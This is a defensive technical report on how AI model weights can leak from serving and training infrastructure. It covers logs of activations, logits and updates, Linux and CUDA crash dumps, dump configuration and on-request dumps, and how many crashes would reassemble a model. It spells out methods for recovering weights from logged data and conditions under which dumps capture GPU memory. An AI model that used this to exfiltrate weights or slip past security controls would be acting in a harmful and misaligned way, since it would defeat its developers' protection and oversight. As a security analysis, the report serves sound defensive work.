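# Logs, telemetry, crash dumps and debugging interfaces as unintended paths for model weights

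## Where model weights sit while a model is being served

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its architecture, the plan of the calculations that use them. A company that sells access to a large model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and gives users only an inference API, an interface that takes in a prompt and sends back an answer. The same servers also produce diagnostic output for the engineers who run and repair them, including logs, metrics, error traces, performance profiles and crash dumps. Engineers sometimes also have debugging access, which lets them attach a tool to a running server and look at its memory directly. Diagnostic output and debugging access both exist to get information out of a server, and that server also holds the weights.

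### What weights are and why a thief wants them

Programs hold weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns is a tensor with 100 million entries, and a large language model contains many tensors. Tensors also hold the model's intermediate results, called activations, and its logits, the raw scores from which the server picks the next token (a word or a piece of one). Activations and logits change with every prompt, but weights don't, so a copy of the weights made at one time is as good as a copy made at any other.

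The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each parameter is a learned number, and the storage a model needs is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters takes 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter, or 2 TB at two bytes.

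The size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes of plain text, so a terabyte equals roughly 170 million such answers. But size helps only while large transfers look unusual, and a crash dump from a machine with a lot of memory is normally large.

The main reason to steal weights is to save money. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights does not have to pay for training, collect data or do the research. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The thief also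 escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, because the service enforces them. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

There is plenty of demand for model weights. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. It accuses six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The advisory is decent evidence of how much effort companies will put into getting even an imitation of a model. It isn't evidence of weight theft, because distillation only uses the answers a model gives through its API.

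### From encrypted storage to the GPU

When model weights are not in use, they are stored as files, which a careful operator encrypts. The encrypted files can be kept in ordinary cloud storage because they are nearly useless without the key, although a thief could keep them and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to be broken. When a server starts up, it copies the encrypted files and requests the decryption key from a separate key server.

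In a conventional deployment, the server presents its credentials, receives the key and decrypts the weights into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to its main processor. Anyone with full administrative control of that machine can then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operator cannot read, even through the operating system kernel. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of the code and settings it is running.

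In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, attestation decides who gets the key:

1. The program inside the TEE sends the key server an attestation that contains a freshly made public key.
2. The key server checks the signature and the measurements in the attestation, which are hashes of the program and of the software that started it.
3. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it back. Only the program inside the TEE can open it.

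The weights then have to reach the accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic, which for most large models are GPUs. Designs differ in whether readable weights ever appear in host memory on the way. If the GPU has its own TEE and obtains the key itself, the host only passes along encrypted weights. In another design, the main processor also has a TEE, which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. If the GPU has no TEE, the processor's TEE has to send it the weights unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as not airtight.

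Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a design for hardware that is only partly ready. A small loader program runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. Most of the inference software stays outside, where engineers can change it often without touching the parts that matter for secrecy. The loader accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic still relied on its computing providers for protection against physical attack and against a malicious hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines).

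A large model rarely fits on one GPU. If each GPU has 100 GB of memory, a 1 TB model needs at least ten, and in practice more, because activations and other working data take up space in the same memory. The serving software therefore divides the weight tensors among a group of GPUs, which pass intermediate results to one another over fast links, so each GPU holds only a fraction of the model. A busy service runs many such groups side by side, each with a full set of weights.

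### Why the weights have to be readable

The basic operation in a neural network is to multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. For a weight matrix *W* and an input *x*, each output is

*yᵢ* = *Wᵢ₁x₁* + *Wᵢ₂x₂* + … + *Wᵢₙxₙ*

A model can't compute correctly with weights under ordinary encryption. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the weight 2 is replaced with its encrypted form, which looks like a random number, the result is meaningless. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and they treat full decryption as a requirement.

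Encryption at rest does not protect weights while a model is being served. The encryption controls that RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends for deployed models cover the generation, storage and transfer of weights, but not their use in serving. During serving, the weights sit in GPU memory in usable form for as long as the service runs, which may be months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-protected AI facilities, therefore calls for tamper protection on the compute cores and accelerator memory, where data are unencrypted during computation.

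### What leaves a server besides answers

A server whose only output was answers would be very hard to run. Nobody could tell whether it was overloaded, why it had slowed down or what had made it crash. Operators therefore collect a good deal more:

| Output | What engineers use it for | What it normally contains |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Following what the server did | Lines of text: a request arrived, a file loaded, an operation failed |
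| Metrics | Watching load and health over time | Numbers such as requests per second or GPU memory in use |
| Error traces | Finding the code that failed | The chain of function calls at the failure, sometimes with the values in them |
| Profiles | Finding out why the server is slow | Time and memory for each operation, often with the shapes of tensors |
| Core dumps (crash dumps) | Reconstructing a failure afterwards | The program's memory and state; a GPU core dump does this for the GPU |
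| Live inspection | Examining a fault as it happens | Whatever the debugging tool can reach |

Servers continuously send metrics and many events, called telemetry, to monitoring systems. Where data goes matters as much as what it contains, because monitoring systems, log archives and crash-report stores run on separate machines from the server that holds the weights. Many more people can often read data on those machines, and another company sometimes runs them.

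A TEE stops outsiders from reading the data inside it, but it does not stop the program inside from writing that data out. Attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore also require the program to do nothing with decrypted weights beyond what inference needs, and in particular not to send them out through its own communication channel. They also expect the TEE to switch off breakpoints, traces and counters, and they warn about debug mode, which turns such functions back on.

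All the outputs in the table come from code written to copy data from one place to another. Side channels are different because nothing copies the secret, and an observer has to infer it from a physical or statistical trace. For example, if a program skips every multiplication by zero, a calculation with many zeros finishes sooner, and an observer who times it precisely learns a little about the numbers without reading them. Power use and radio emissions can reveal information in the same way.

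RAND puts side-channel attacks and "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" in different categories of ways to steal weights. A crash dump that contains weights is one of those copies. The distinction matters because the remedies hardly overlap. Against side channels, RAND proposes added noise, time delays and model inference that always takes the same time. These don't protect a memory dump, because an attacker can read the exact values from it without having to deduce them. But a specific piece of code creates an explicit copy, and engineers can find that code and restrict or remove it. Side channels are harder to enumerate, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

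Performance counters, which count events inside a chip, are a borderline case because they are built in to take measurements but usually reveal secrets only indirectly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list them with memory dumps among the features that could bypass the boundary of a confidential accelerator.

### Five levels of security, and who the attackers are

How much this matters depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, collected 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels by the kind of operation each should withstand.

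| Level | Operations it should likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

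RAND says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop these operations, which is weaker than its wording for the other levels. It wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft targets 2028 or 2029, describe the opponent as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Confidential computing first appears at SL4. At SL5, security takes such priority over keeping the service running that engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault.

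Leading developers appear to be some distance away. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a December 2026 *Financial Times* report on security reviews of the two companies, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact rating but a weaker reason to doubt the general picture, because Anthropic's own risk report in August had put nation-state attackers with new chains of unknown vulnerabilities outside the scope of its current safeguards.

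RAND's levels assume that skill is scarce, so a small group cannot do what an intelligence agency does. AI systems that can hack weaken that assumption. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and argues that future tests probably need live defenders because the agents have outgrown simpler settings. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a competitor's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

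For diagnostic output, the breadth of these attacks may matter more than their sophistication. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) identifies the larger danger as adversaries who work faster and over a wider surface with fewer resources, rather than the mass production of exploits. A forgotten folder of crash files used to be safe partly because looking for it was tedious, which deters software agents much less than people. Model weights have also become more valuable to steal, since whoever takes the weights of a model that hacks well can use it for hacking without the developer's safeguards.

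## What counts as weights leaving the system

When a crash file contains an exact copy of a weight tensor, weights have clearly left the server. A log of activations, or a line recording that a certain tensor has 8,192 rows, is a less clear case. A rule against weights in diagnostic output has to settle such cases by how much of the model a reader could reconstruct, because the label on the data is a poor guide.

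### Copies, computed values and metadata

Diagnostic content falls into three classes: direct copies, computed values and metadata. Direct copies are the weights themselves, in whole or in part. Computed values are the results of calculations with the weights. On an inference server, these are activations and logits. On a training machine, they also include gradients and weight updates. Gradients measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight, and weight updates are the changes that training then makes. Metadata, such as shapes, timings and memory addresses, describes the model or the run but leaves out the numbers inside the tensors.

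Some cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. If a server rounds its weights from two bytes each to one before using them, the rounded weights still count as a direct copy because they run as a model, even though a scanner looking for exact matches to the original file would miss them. Compressed and reordered tensors also count as direct copies. The average of a tensor with 67 million entries depends on every weight but reveals practically nothing about any of them, because one equation cannot determine 67 million unknowns. However, enough different sums of the same weights can determine them, and a neural network produces such sums all the time.

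### Recovering a linear layer from a log

A linear layer is the multiplication of inputs by weights described earlier, or *y* = *Wx* for short. Each logged pair of input and output supplies one equation for every row of *W*. A row contains *n* unknown weights, one for each input, so *n* pairs supply enough equations. They have exactly one solution if the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a combination of the others. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, the whole log reads *Y* = *WX*, and therefore

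*W* = *YX*⁻¹

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The log records that the input (3, 4) gave (2, 15) and that (1, 2) gave (0, 7). If the top row of *W* is (*a*, *b*), then

3*a* + 4*b* = 2
*a* + 2*b* = 0

so *a* = 2 and *b* = −1. The same steps with 15 and 7 on the right give (1, 3) for the bottom row. The log contained no weights, and two lines of it were enough to find all four.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes an attack that ends by solving a linear system for the last layer's weights. The attacker can do this after recovering the earlier layers and calculating the last layer's inputs.

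A square layer with *n* = 8,192 has about 67 million weights (8,192²), which take 134 MB at two bytes each. To reveal them, the log needs 8,192 input-output pairs of 16,384 numbers each, which take 268 MB. This is twice the size of the layer, so a thief would prefer to copy the layer itself. But a server computes one pair for every token, so a single document of 8,192 tokens could supply enough pairs for every linear layer that processes all of it. Logging averages doesn't prevent this, because the average of several outputs is *W* times the average of their inputs, so each averaged pair is as useful as an ordinary one.

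### What rounding, nonlinear layers and partial logs change

Servers compute with rounded numbers, and solving the equations can magnify the rounding errors. BF16, a common two-byte format, keeps between two and three significant digits. If the log above had 15.1 instead of 15, an error of 0.7%, the bottom row would come out as (1.1, 2.95), and one weight would be off by 10%. With many more pairs than unknowns, a least-squares fit averages out much of the error. If the server stores its weights on a coarse grid, such as 8-bit numbers, rounding a good estimate to the nearest grid point may recover the exact value.

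Models also put nonlinear functions between their linear layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because of these functions, the simple inverse no longer applies when a log records only what enters and leaves a larger block. It still applies when the log records values directly before and after each matrix multiplication.

Recovery from such a block is harder but possible, at least on a small scale. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered complete transformer blocks of up to about 1.05 million parameters, using inputs they chose and the block's output at the last token. At the largest size, the rebuilt block's outputs were off by at most 0.8% when the original ran in BF16, and by less than one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter,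 and each query returned 256 numbers, for a total of 67 to 120 returned numbers per parameter. With a log of every multiplication in a square layer, recovery needs only two numbers per parameter. Recovery from detailed activation logs therefore takes much less data, and it doesn't require anyone to choose the inputs.

Zheng and colleagues worked with synthetic blocks whose architecture they knew. They also did not recover every original matrix, because many sets of matrices produce exactly the same outputs. This ambiguity does little to protect a developer, since a thief who wants a working model can use any of those sets.

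The effect of partial logging depends on what the log omits. If it keeps all the inputs but only half the outputs, half the rows of *W* are still recoverable. If it samples one token in a thousand, someone reading the log has to wait for about 8.2 million tokens, which a busy service processes quickly. Logs reveal less when the inputs lack variety. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model whose inputs used only 8 of 64 possible directions. In one matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could then change without affecting any output, so no log of outputs could reveal them. However, a thief wouldn't need those weights if future inputs resembled the logged ones.

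### What Carlini and colleagues recovered through an API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes the best-known recovery of weights from a commercial model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models through the public API, with OpenAI's permission and without access to logs.

A language model's final layer turns a hidden state of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*: GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while the LLaMA models have widths of 4,096 to 8,192. Every logit vector is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of the weight matrix. After slightly more than *h* vectors, further ones add no new directions. Counting the directions gives *h*, and the directions themselves give the final layer up to multiplication by an unknown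 *h* × *h* matrix.

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to raise a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had the full logit vector.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
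| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, and the researchers deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 262 million or 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it and no obvious way to recover earlier layers. They suggested that storing weights at low precision might remove the remaining ambiguity, since only one version of the matrix would contain only the values that precision allows, but finding that version is computationally intractable in general.

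Later researchers have studied how to recover deeper layers, though not in production models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines in theory how to recover attention layers, including when the returned values are inexact. Zheng and colleagues describe concurrent work by Lin and colleagues on small models with several layers, which used very high-precision arithmetic and needed more of the model's internal output. These attacks involve feeding in arbitrary vectors and reading a block's output directly, while a commercial API accepts text and returns results from the end of the model. The API still doesn't provide the access that would make deeper recovery practical, but an activation log could supply much of it.

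### Logs that keep full logit vectors

Anyone who can read a log of full logit vectors can skip the most expensive part of Carlini and colleagues' attack. They don't need logit bias or thousands of dollars' worth of queries, and the changes OpenAI and Google made to their APIs don't affect the log. For a model with a width of 8,192, about nine answers of 1,000 tokens each would be enough for the attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per logit, those 9,000 vectors take up about 1.8 GB. Ordinary traffic would probably be sufficient, because the attack works with random prompts and only requires hidden states that point in enough different directions.

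If the log also contains the final hidden states, it holds both the inputs and the outputs of a linear layer, so *W* can be recovered as before, without the unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Even if the log omits the hidden states, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a full set of output probabilities determines the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. An operator who logs full logits but not activations is therefore still logging the final hidden states in another form.

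Adding noise to the logits gives limited protection. In Khilar's toy model, the width was still readable when the random noise was about as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the logits to hide the width while keeping the model useful. This is worth trying for an API whose customers want logits. For a log, it is simpler to store only the score of the chosen token, or the top few scores.

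### Updates and a reader who already has the starting model

Training machines also keep logs. The SL5 draft puts training and fine-tuning in the same Weight Enclaves as inference. These enclaves are the isolated subnetworks where systems with direct access to protected weights run. Gradients belong with the computed values because they can reveal a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Milli and colleagues that access to gradients is enough to copy a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit.

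Weight updates are even more revealing to anyone who has the earlier weights, because adding the update to them gives the new model. Updates can also be very small. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of BF16 weights stay the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next because of rounding. A BF16 weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size, and a typical update is around 0.000003, so a weight larger than about 0.0008 usually doesn't change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a file with only the changed values took 140 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full weights, and was enough to reconstruct the new weights exactly from the old ones. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similar savings in models of 8 to 671 billion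 parameters, with files 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights.

Those savings apply to single steps. Four hundred such files for the 7-billion-parameter model would total 56 GB, four times the size of the model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which 5 to 30% of the parameters differed between more widely spaced checkpoints. Logged updates are therefore most useful to someone whose stolen copy is only slightly out of date.

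When a company fine-tunes an openly published model, only the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights is secret. *BitDelta* (2024) compresses that difference to one bit per weight, which records whether the weight went up or down, plus a scaling factor for each matrix. With the compressed difference, the fine-tuned model keeps most of its performance.

This weakens a defence that relies on limiting how much data leaves. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues cap the outgoing bandwidth of a Weight Enclave so that stealing a model would take too long. They say the cap assumes models much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. At 2 GB a day, a 2 TB model would take about 1,000 days to leave, but an update a hundredth of that size would take about 10 days.

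### When metadata is more than metadata

In an extreme case of the same problem, the numbers look like metadata. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) describes a training method in which each step moves all the weights in a random direction, by a distance that a single number sets. A random-number generator produces the directions from one starting value, the seed. Someone with the original model can therefore repeat the fine-tuning of a 66-billion-parameter model from the seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers, less than 0.1 MB in total. In a log, the seed would look like a configuration setting and the other numbers like an ordinary training metric.

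Most metadata is far less dangerous. A tensor's shape and memory address reveal none of its values, although an intruder could use the address to find them. A checksum of a whole tensor is safe for practical purposes, but an intruder can recover a single two-byte weight from its checksum by trying all 65,536 possible values.

Metadata also makes the other attacks easier. Zheng and colleagues' method requires the attacker to know the architecture, which tensor shapes reveal. OpenAI evidently considered some of this information sensitive, since it asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of its GPT-3.5 models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. RAND treats knowledge of this kind separately from weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*,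 by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify the cost of protection. That approach seems right for shapes and timings too. They deserve a separate decision, but publishing a tensor's shape does not count as a leak of weights.

### What part of a model is worth

A diagnostic file often contains only part of a model, such as the share held by one GPU. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that such a part is worth far less than the whole. This is probably true of most parts, since a model with half its layers missing does not run.

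Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and lost at most 2% on code generation. But they had the complete models and removed the experts that mattered least, whereas a thief with a stray file gets whichever experts are in it. Performance also drops more on other tasks. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested a smaller model on commercial writing tasks in several languages, and removing half the experts lowered scores by 22 percentage points on one task and 25 on another.

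An inexact copy of the whole model is more useful than an exact copy of a small part. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold, then retrained it on roughly 0.01% as much text as the original training had used. It lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test, while random weights given the same retraining did no better than chance. The rounding errors in weights recovered from a log may therefore matter little to someone who can do some retraining.

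Partial leaks also add up, because pieces that leak months apart still fit together if the operator hasn't replaced the model in between. If ten GPUs each hold a tenth of a model, ten files from ten separate failures can contain all of it, even if each file is nearly useless on its own.

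## Crash dumps of processor and GPU memory

Ten crash files can together contain a whole model only if each one includes its GPU's share of the weights. Core dumps are the diagnostic files most likely to contain weights, because they copy raw memory regardless of what it holds. On a server with GPUs, the Linux kernel can write a core dump of host memory, and the GPU driver can separately write one of GPU memory.

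### How Linux writes a core dump

A crash begins with a fault, for example when a program tries to read an address it has no right to use. The processor interrupts the program and passes control to the kernel, which sends the program a signal. By default, certain signals end the process (the running program together with its memory) and produce a core dump, according to *core(5)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual.

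In the simplest setup, the kernel writes the dump to a file named "core" in the program's working directory, up to a size limit set for the process. Many systems instead have the kernel stream the dump to a second program, the crash handler, which runs as root, the administrator account. If the crashed program was in a container, an isolated environment for running software, the handler runs outside it. systemd-coredump, one such handler, normally saves the dump as a compressed file in a central directory, with an index of past crashes.

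Administrators often turn dumps off by setting the size limit to zero. This works when the kernel writes the file itself, but the kernel doesn't enforce the limit on a dump that it streams to a handler. Unless the handler applies the limit, the system may still be collecting dumps.

On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, a dump written inside a container disappears when the container restarts. ScyllaDB's *Collect core dumps*, a guide from a database company, therefore recommends sending dumps to systemd-coredump, which keeps them on the host. This helps with repairing a database, but on a server that holds weights, it preserves a dump that the next restart would otherwise have deleted.

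### What host memory holds while weights load

By default, a Linux crash dump of a process includes anonymous memory, which a program requests for its own use, and omits file-backed memory, which mirrors a file on disk. So whether the dump contains weights depends on how the server loads them. If the server maps an unencrypted weight file into memory and copies it to the GPU from there, the default dump normally omits those pages, but if the server reads the file into its own buffers, the dump includes the weights.

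Decrypted weights normally sit in anonymous memory, because they have no matching file on disk unless the program creates one. Linux dumps anonymous memory by default, so encrypting the stored file can have the side effect of exposing readable weights in a crash dump. This is a reason to control dumps during loading while keeping the stored weights encrypted.

The amount at risk depends on the loader. Suppose a 1 TB model is split over two servers, so that each loads 500 GB. A loader that passes the weights through a 4 GB buffer exposes at most 4 GB in a crash, while one that first reads everything into host memory can expose all 500 GB.

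The risk can continue after loading, because programs seldom erase a buffer when they free it. The old bytes may stay in the process's memory until new data overwrites them or the process returns that memory to the kernel. Some servers also keep weights in host memory deliberately, either because the GPUs are too small to hold them all or so that an idle model can be reloaded quickly. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has a sleep mode that can keep an idle model's weights in host memory.

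Both the 2020 manual and Debian's *core.5*, a newer edition, describe how a program can ask the kernel to leave a region of its memory out of dumps. A loader could mark its weight buffers this way with little effort, but any buffer left unmarked could still appear in a dump. Linux dumps normally exclude GPU memory, because the kernel never dumps memory-mapped device pages such as a graphics frame buffer.

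### What a GPU core dump contains

Engineers want GPU dumps because ordinary error messages about GPU faults are often wrong. The processor queues work for the GPU and carries on, so it may detect a fault only during a later, unrelated operation. In *CUDA Core Dump* (August 2025), an account from the vLLM project, Kaichao You gives an example from the model GLM-4.5V. The error message pointed to the code for communication between GPUs, but a GPU core dump showed that the fault was in a function that encodes the positions of tokens.

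CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, produces such a dump in four steps:

1. A thread on the GPU uses an invalid address, and the hardware reports an exception to the driver.
2. The driver collects the state of each of the GPU's processing units.
3. The driver writes that state to a file, together with the contents of GPU memory.
4. The driver aborts the host program, which normally causes Linux to dump host memory as well.

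One GPU fault can therefore leave two files. Kaichao You found the second file hard to analyse and of little use for debugging, but it could still hold weights, for the reasons given above.

GPU crash dumps are off by default, according to *CUDA-GDB*, NVIDIA's debugger manual for CUDA 13.3. Once an engineer turns them on, a dump includes every memory region the driver can access. A large model fills nearly all of a GPU's memory, so Kaichao You calls a full dump impractical, at hundreds of GiB. The driver can still write the file if the disk has room.

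Engineers can also read the files with NVIDIA's debugger. zdevito (2022) showed that the debugger can recover the name of the function that was running, its parameters and the values stored at given memory addresses, even if the program was built without debugging information. NVIDIA points out that this doesn't require a GPU, so anyone with the file, the free debugger and enough disk space can do it.

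### Leaving the memory out

Engineers can limit what a GPU dump contains by using NVIDIA's separate flags for omitting global, shared, local and constant memory. The weights are in global memory, which is by far the largest. Shared and local memory are small working areas for the running threads, and constant memory holds such things as a function's parameters.

Kaichao You recommends setting all of these flags and shows that the resulting dump still identifies the faulty function. In one test, that function filled memory with a constant, and the dump showed that it was working on a suspiciously large area. This was enough to find the two lines of Python responsible. For harder bugs, Kaichao You suggests reproducing the fault in a small example, which wouldn't need real weights either. A GPU dump therefore keeps most of its debugging value without the memory that holds the model.

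Even this reduced dump may contain some weights, because none of the listed flags leaves out registers, which hold numbers inside the processing units during a calculation. An H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has about 34 MB of registers, less than 0.1% of the size of the weights it might hold. NVIDIA also offers a log-only option, which is the safer default for a server with secret weights because it records the type of error and where in the code it occurred but writes no dump file.

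The main flag may not keep weights out of a dump. NVIDIA's debugger manual describes it as omitting global memory, but NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, the reference for programs that configure dumps, describes it as omitting global data "that does not belong to any context". A context is a program's working state on a GPU, and weights normally belong to one, so on a literal reading the flag would not omit them.

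Reports differ on whether these flags keep global memory out of the dump. A log in *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, Kaichao You's follow-up article, shows 0 bytes of global memory written with the flags set. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a user with the same flags reports a log line showing about 60.7 GB, and nobody explains why. An old driver may be the cause, because the thread mentions an H100 with driver version 535, which dates from CUDA 12.2, and NVIDIA's documentation recommends these flags only from CUDA 12.5 onwards. If the older driver ignored them, the user would have got a full dump without any warning. Operators should therefore check the size of a real dump on their driver version, using a model whose weights are not secret.

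Kaichao You also advises against enabling GPU dumps in production, but the reason is speed, since the GPU has to do extra checks whenever threads finish. Operators who can tolerate the slowdown therefore have no reason from this advice to keep dumps off. NVIDIA even has a flag that turns off the extra checks, though using it means missing some faults.

### Dumps on request, and who controls the settings

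A GPU dump doesn't require a crash. With another setting, also off by default, the driver opens a communication channel for each new CUDA program and produces a dump whenever someone writes to it. Kaichao You uses this to find out why a GPU function has frozen. Because anyone who can write to the channel can trigger a copy of GPU memory, its permissions matter as much as those on the weight files.

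Operators can configure dumps from inside the program or through environment variables, which are settings that a program receives at launch. Environment variables set before CUDA starts permanently take precedence over conflicting settings in the program. NVIDIA chose this rule to avoid disrupting people who already relied on the variables. A server's own code therefore can't turn off dumps that its launch configuration has turned on, so reviewing the code alone is not enough. The in-program interface also lets the server run a function before the driver collects any data, which an operator could use to raise an alarm.

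NVIDIA's two documents give different default names for dump files. One starts with "core" and the time and ends in ".nvcudmp", and the other starts with "core.cuda". A script that cleans up old dumps could miss all of them if it looks for only one of these names. Operators can also choose their own file names or stream the dump into another program. A streamed dump may never appear on the server's disk.

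Confidential computing closes this path by default. NVIDIA supports core dumps on a GPU in confidential mode only if the operator has also turned on debug mode.

AMD documents no separate switch for enabling GPU dumps. Its software follows the ordinary Linux size limit for core dumps, so an administrator who raises the limit to debug a normal program also permits GPU dumps. AMD says that the GPU file contains the state of the processing units, their queues and their running threads, but does not say whether it includes the contents of GPU memory. Until an operator has tested this, it is prudent to assume that it does.

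Dumps can pile up without anyone having decided to keep them. *Disable core dumping on ROCm UT workflows*, a change note from the major machine-learning project PyTorch, records that the project's AMD test machines were running out of disk space because of core dumps. The size limit for dumps was set to "unlimited", and the developers reduced it to zero. The developers noticed the problem because the disks filled up. On a machine with more storage, the files might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

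### From the server to a shared store

Many operators collect dumps centrally, because the engineer who fixes the fault rarely works on the machine where it happened. Kaichao You suggests saving dumps to a persistent directory, since a container may disappear after a failure. The RAPIDS Accelerator documentation, *GPU Core Dumps*, describes how this NVIDIA add-on to the data-processing system Spark can copy a GPU dump to a file system shared by many machines while the driver is still producing it. Alternatively, a log-collection service can pick up the dump with the other files in the log directory.

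In the second arrangement, anyone who may read the logs can probably read the dump as well. The documentation's example uses lightweight dumps, which omit GPU memory, and it warns that log collectors may have size limits too low for large dumps. Lightweight dumps and size limits are meant to save space, but they also help prevent weights from leaking. A dump can also be moved from a well-guarded network to a weaker one, and Microsoft once said that a signing key was probably stolen this way.

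### How many crashes it takes to collect a model

Suppose a 1 TB model is split evenly over sixteen GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Each GPU holds 62.5 GB of weights, which leaves 17.5 GB for everything else. A full dump of one GPU contains a sixteenth of the model. If each crash dumps one GPU, chosen at random, some parts of the model will appear in several dumps before others appear in any.

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. If a reader already has *k* different shares, the chance that the next crash adds a new one is (16 − *k*)/16, so the average wait for it is 16/(16 − *k*) crashes. Adding up the waits from *k* = 0 to *k* = 15 gives

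16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) = 16 × *H*₁₆ ≈ 54.1

where *H*₁₆ stands for the sum in brackets. The early shares come quickly, and the last one takes sixteen crashes on average:

| Different shares collected | Share of the model | Average number of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 50% | 10.6 |
| 12 | 75% | 20.8 |
| 15 | 94% | 38.1 |
| 16 | 100% | 54.1 |

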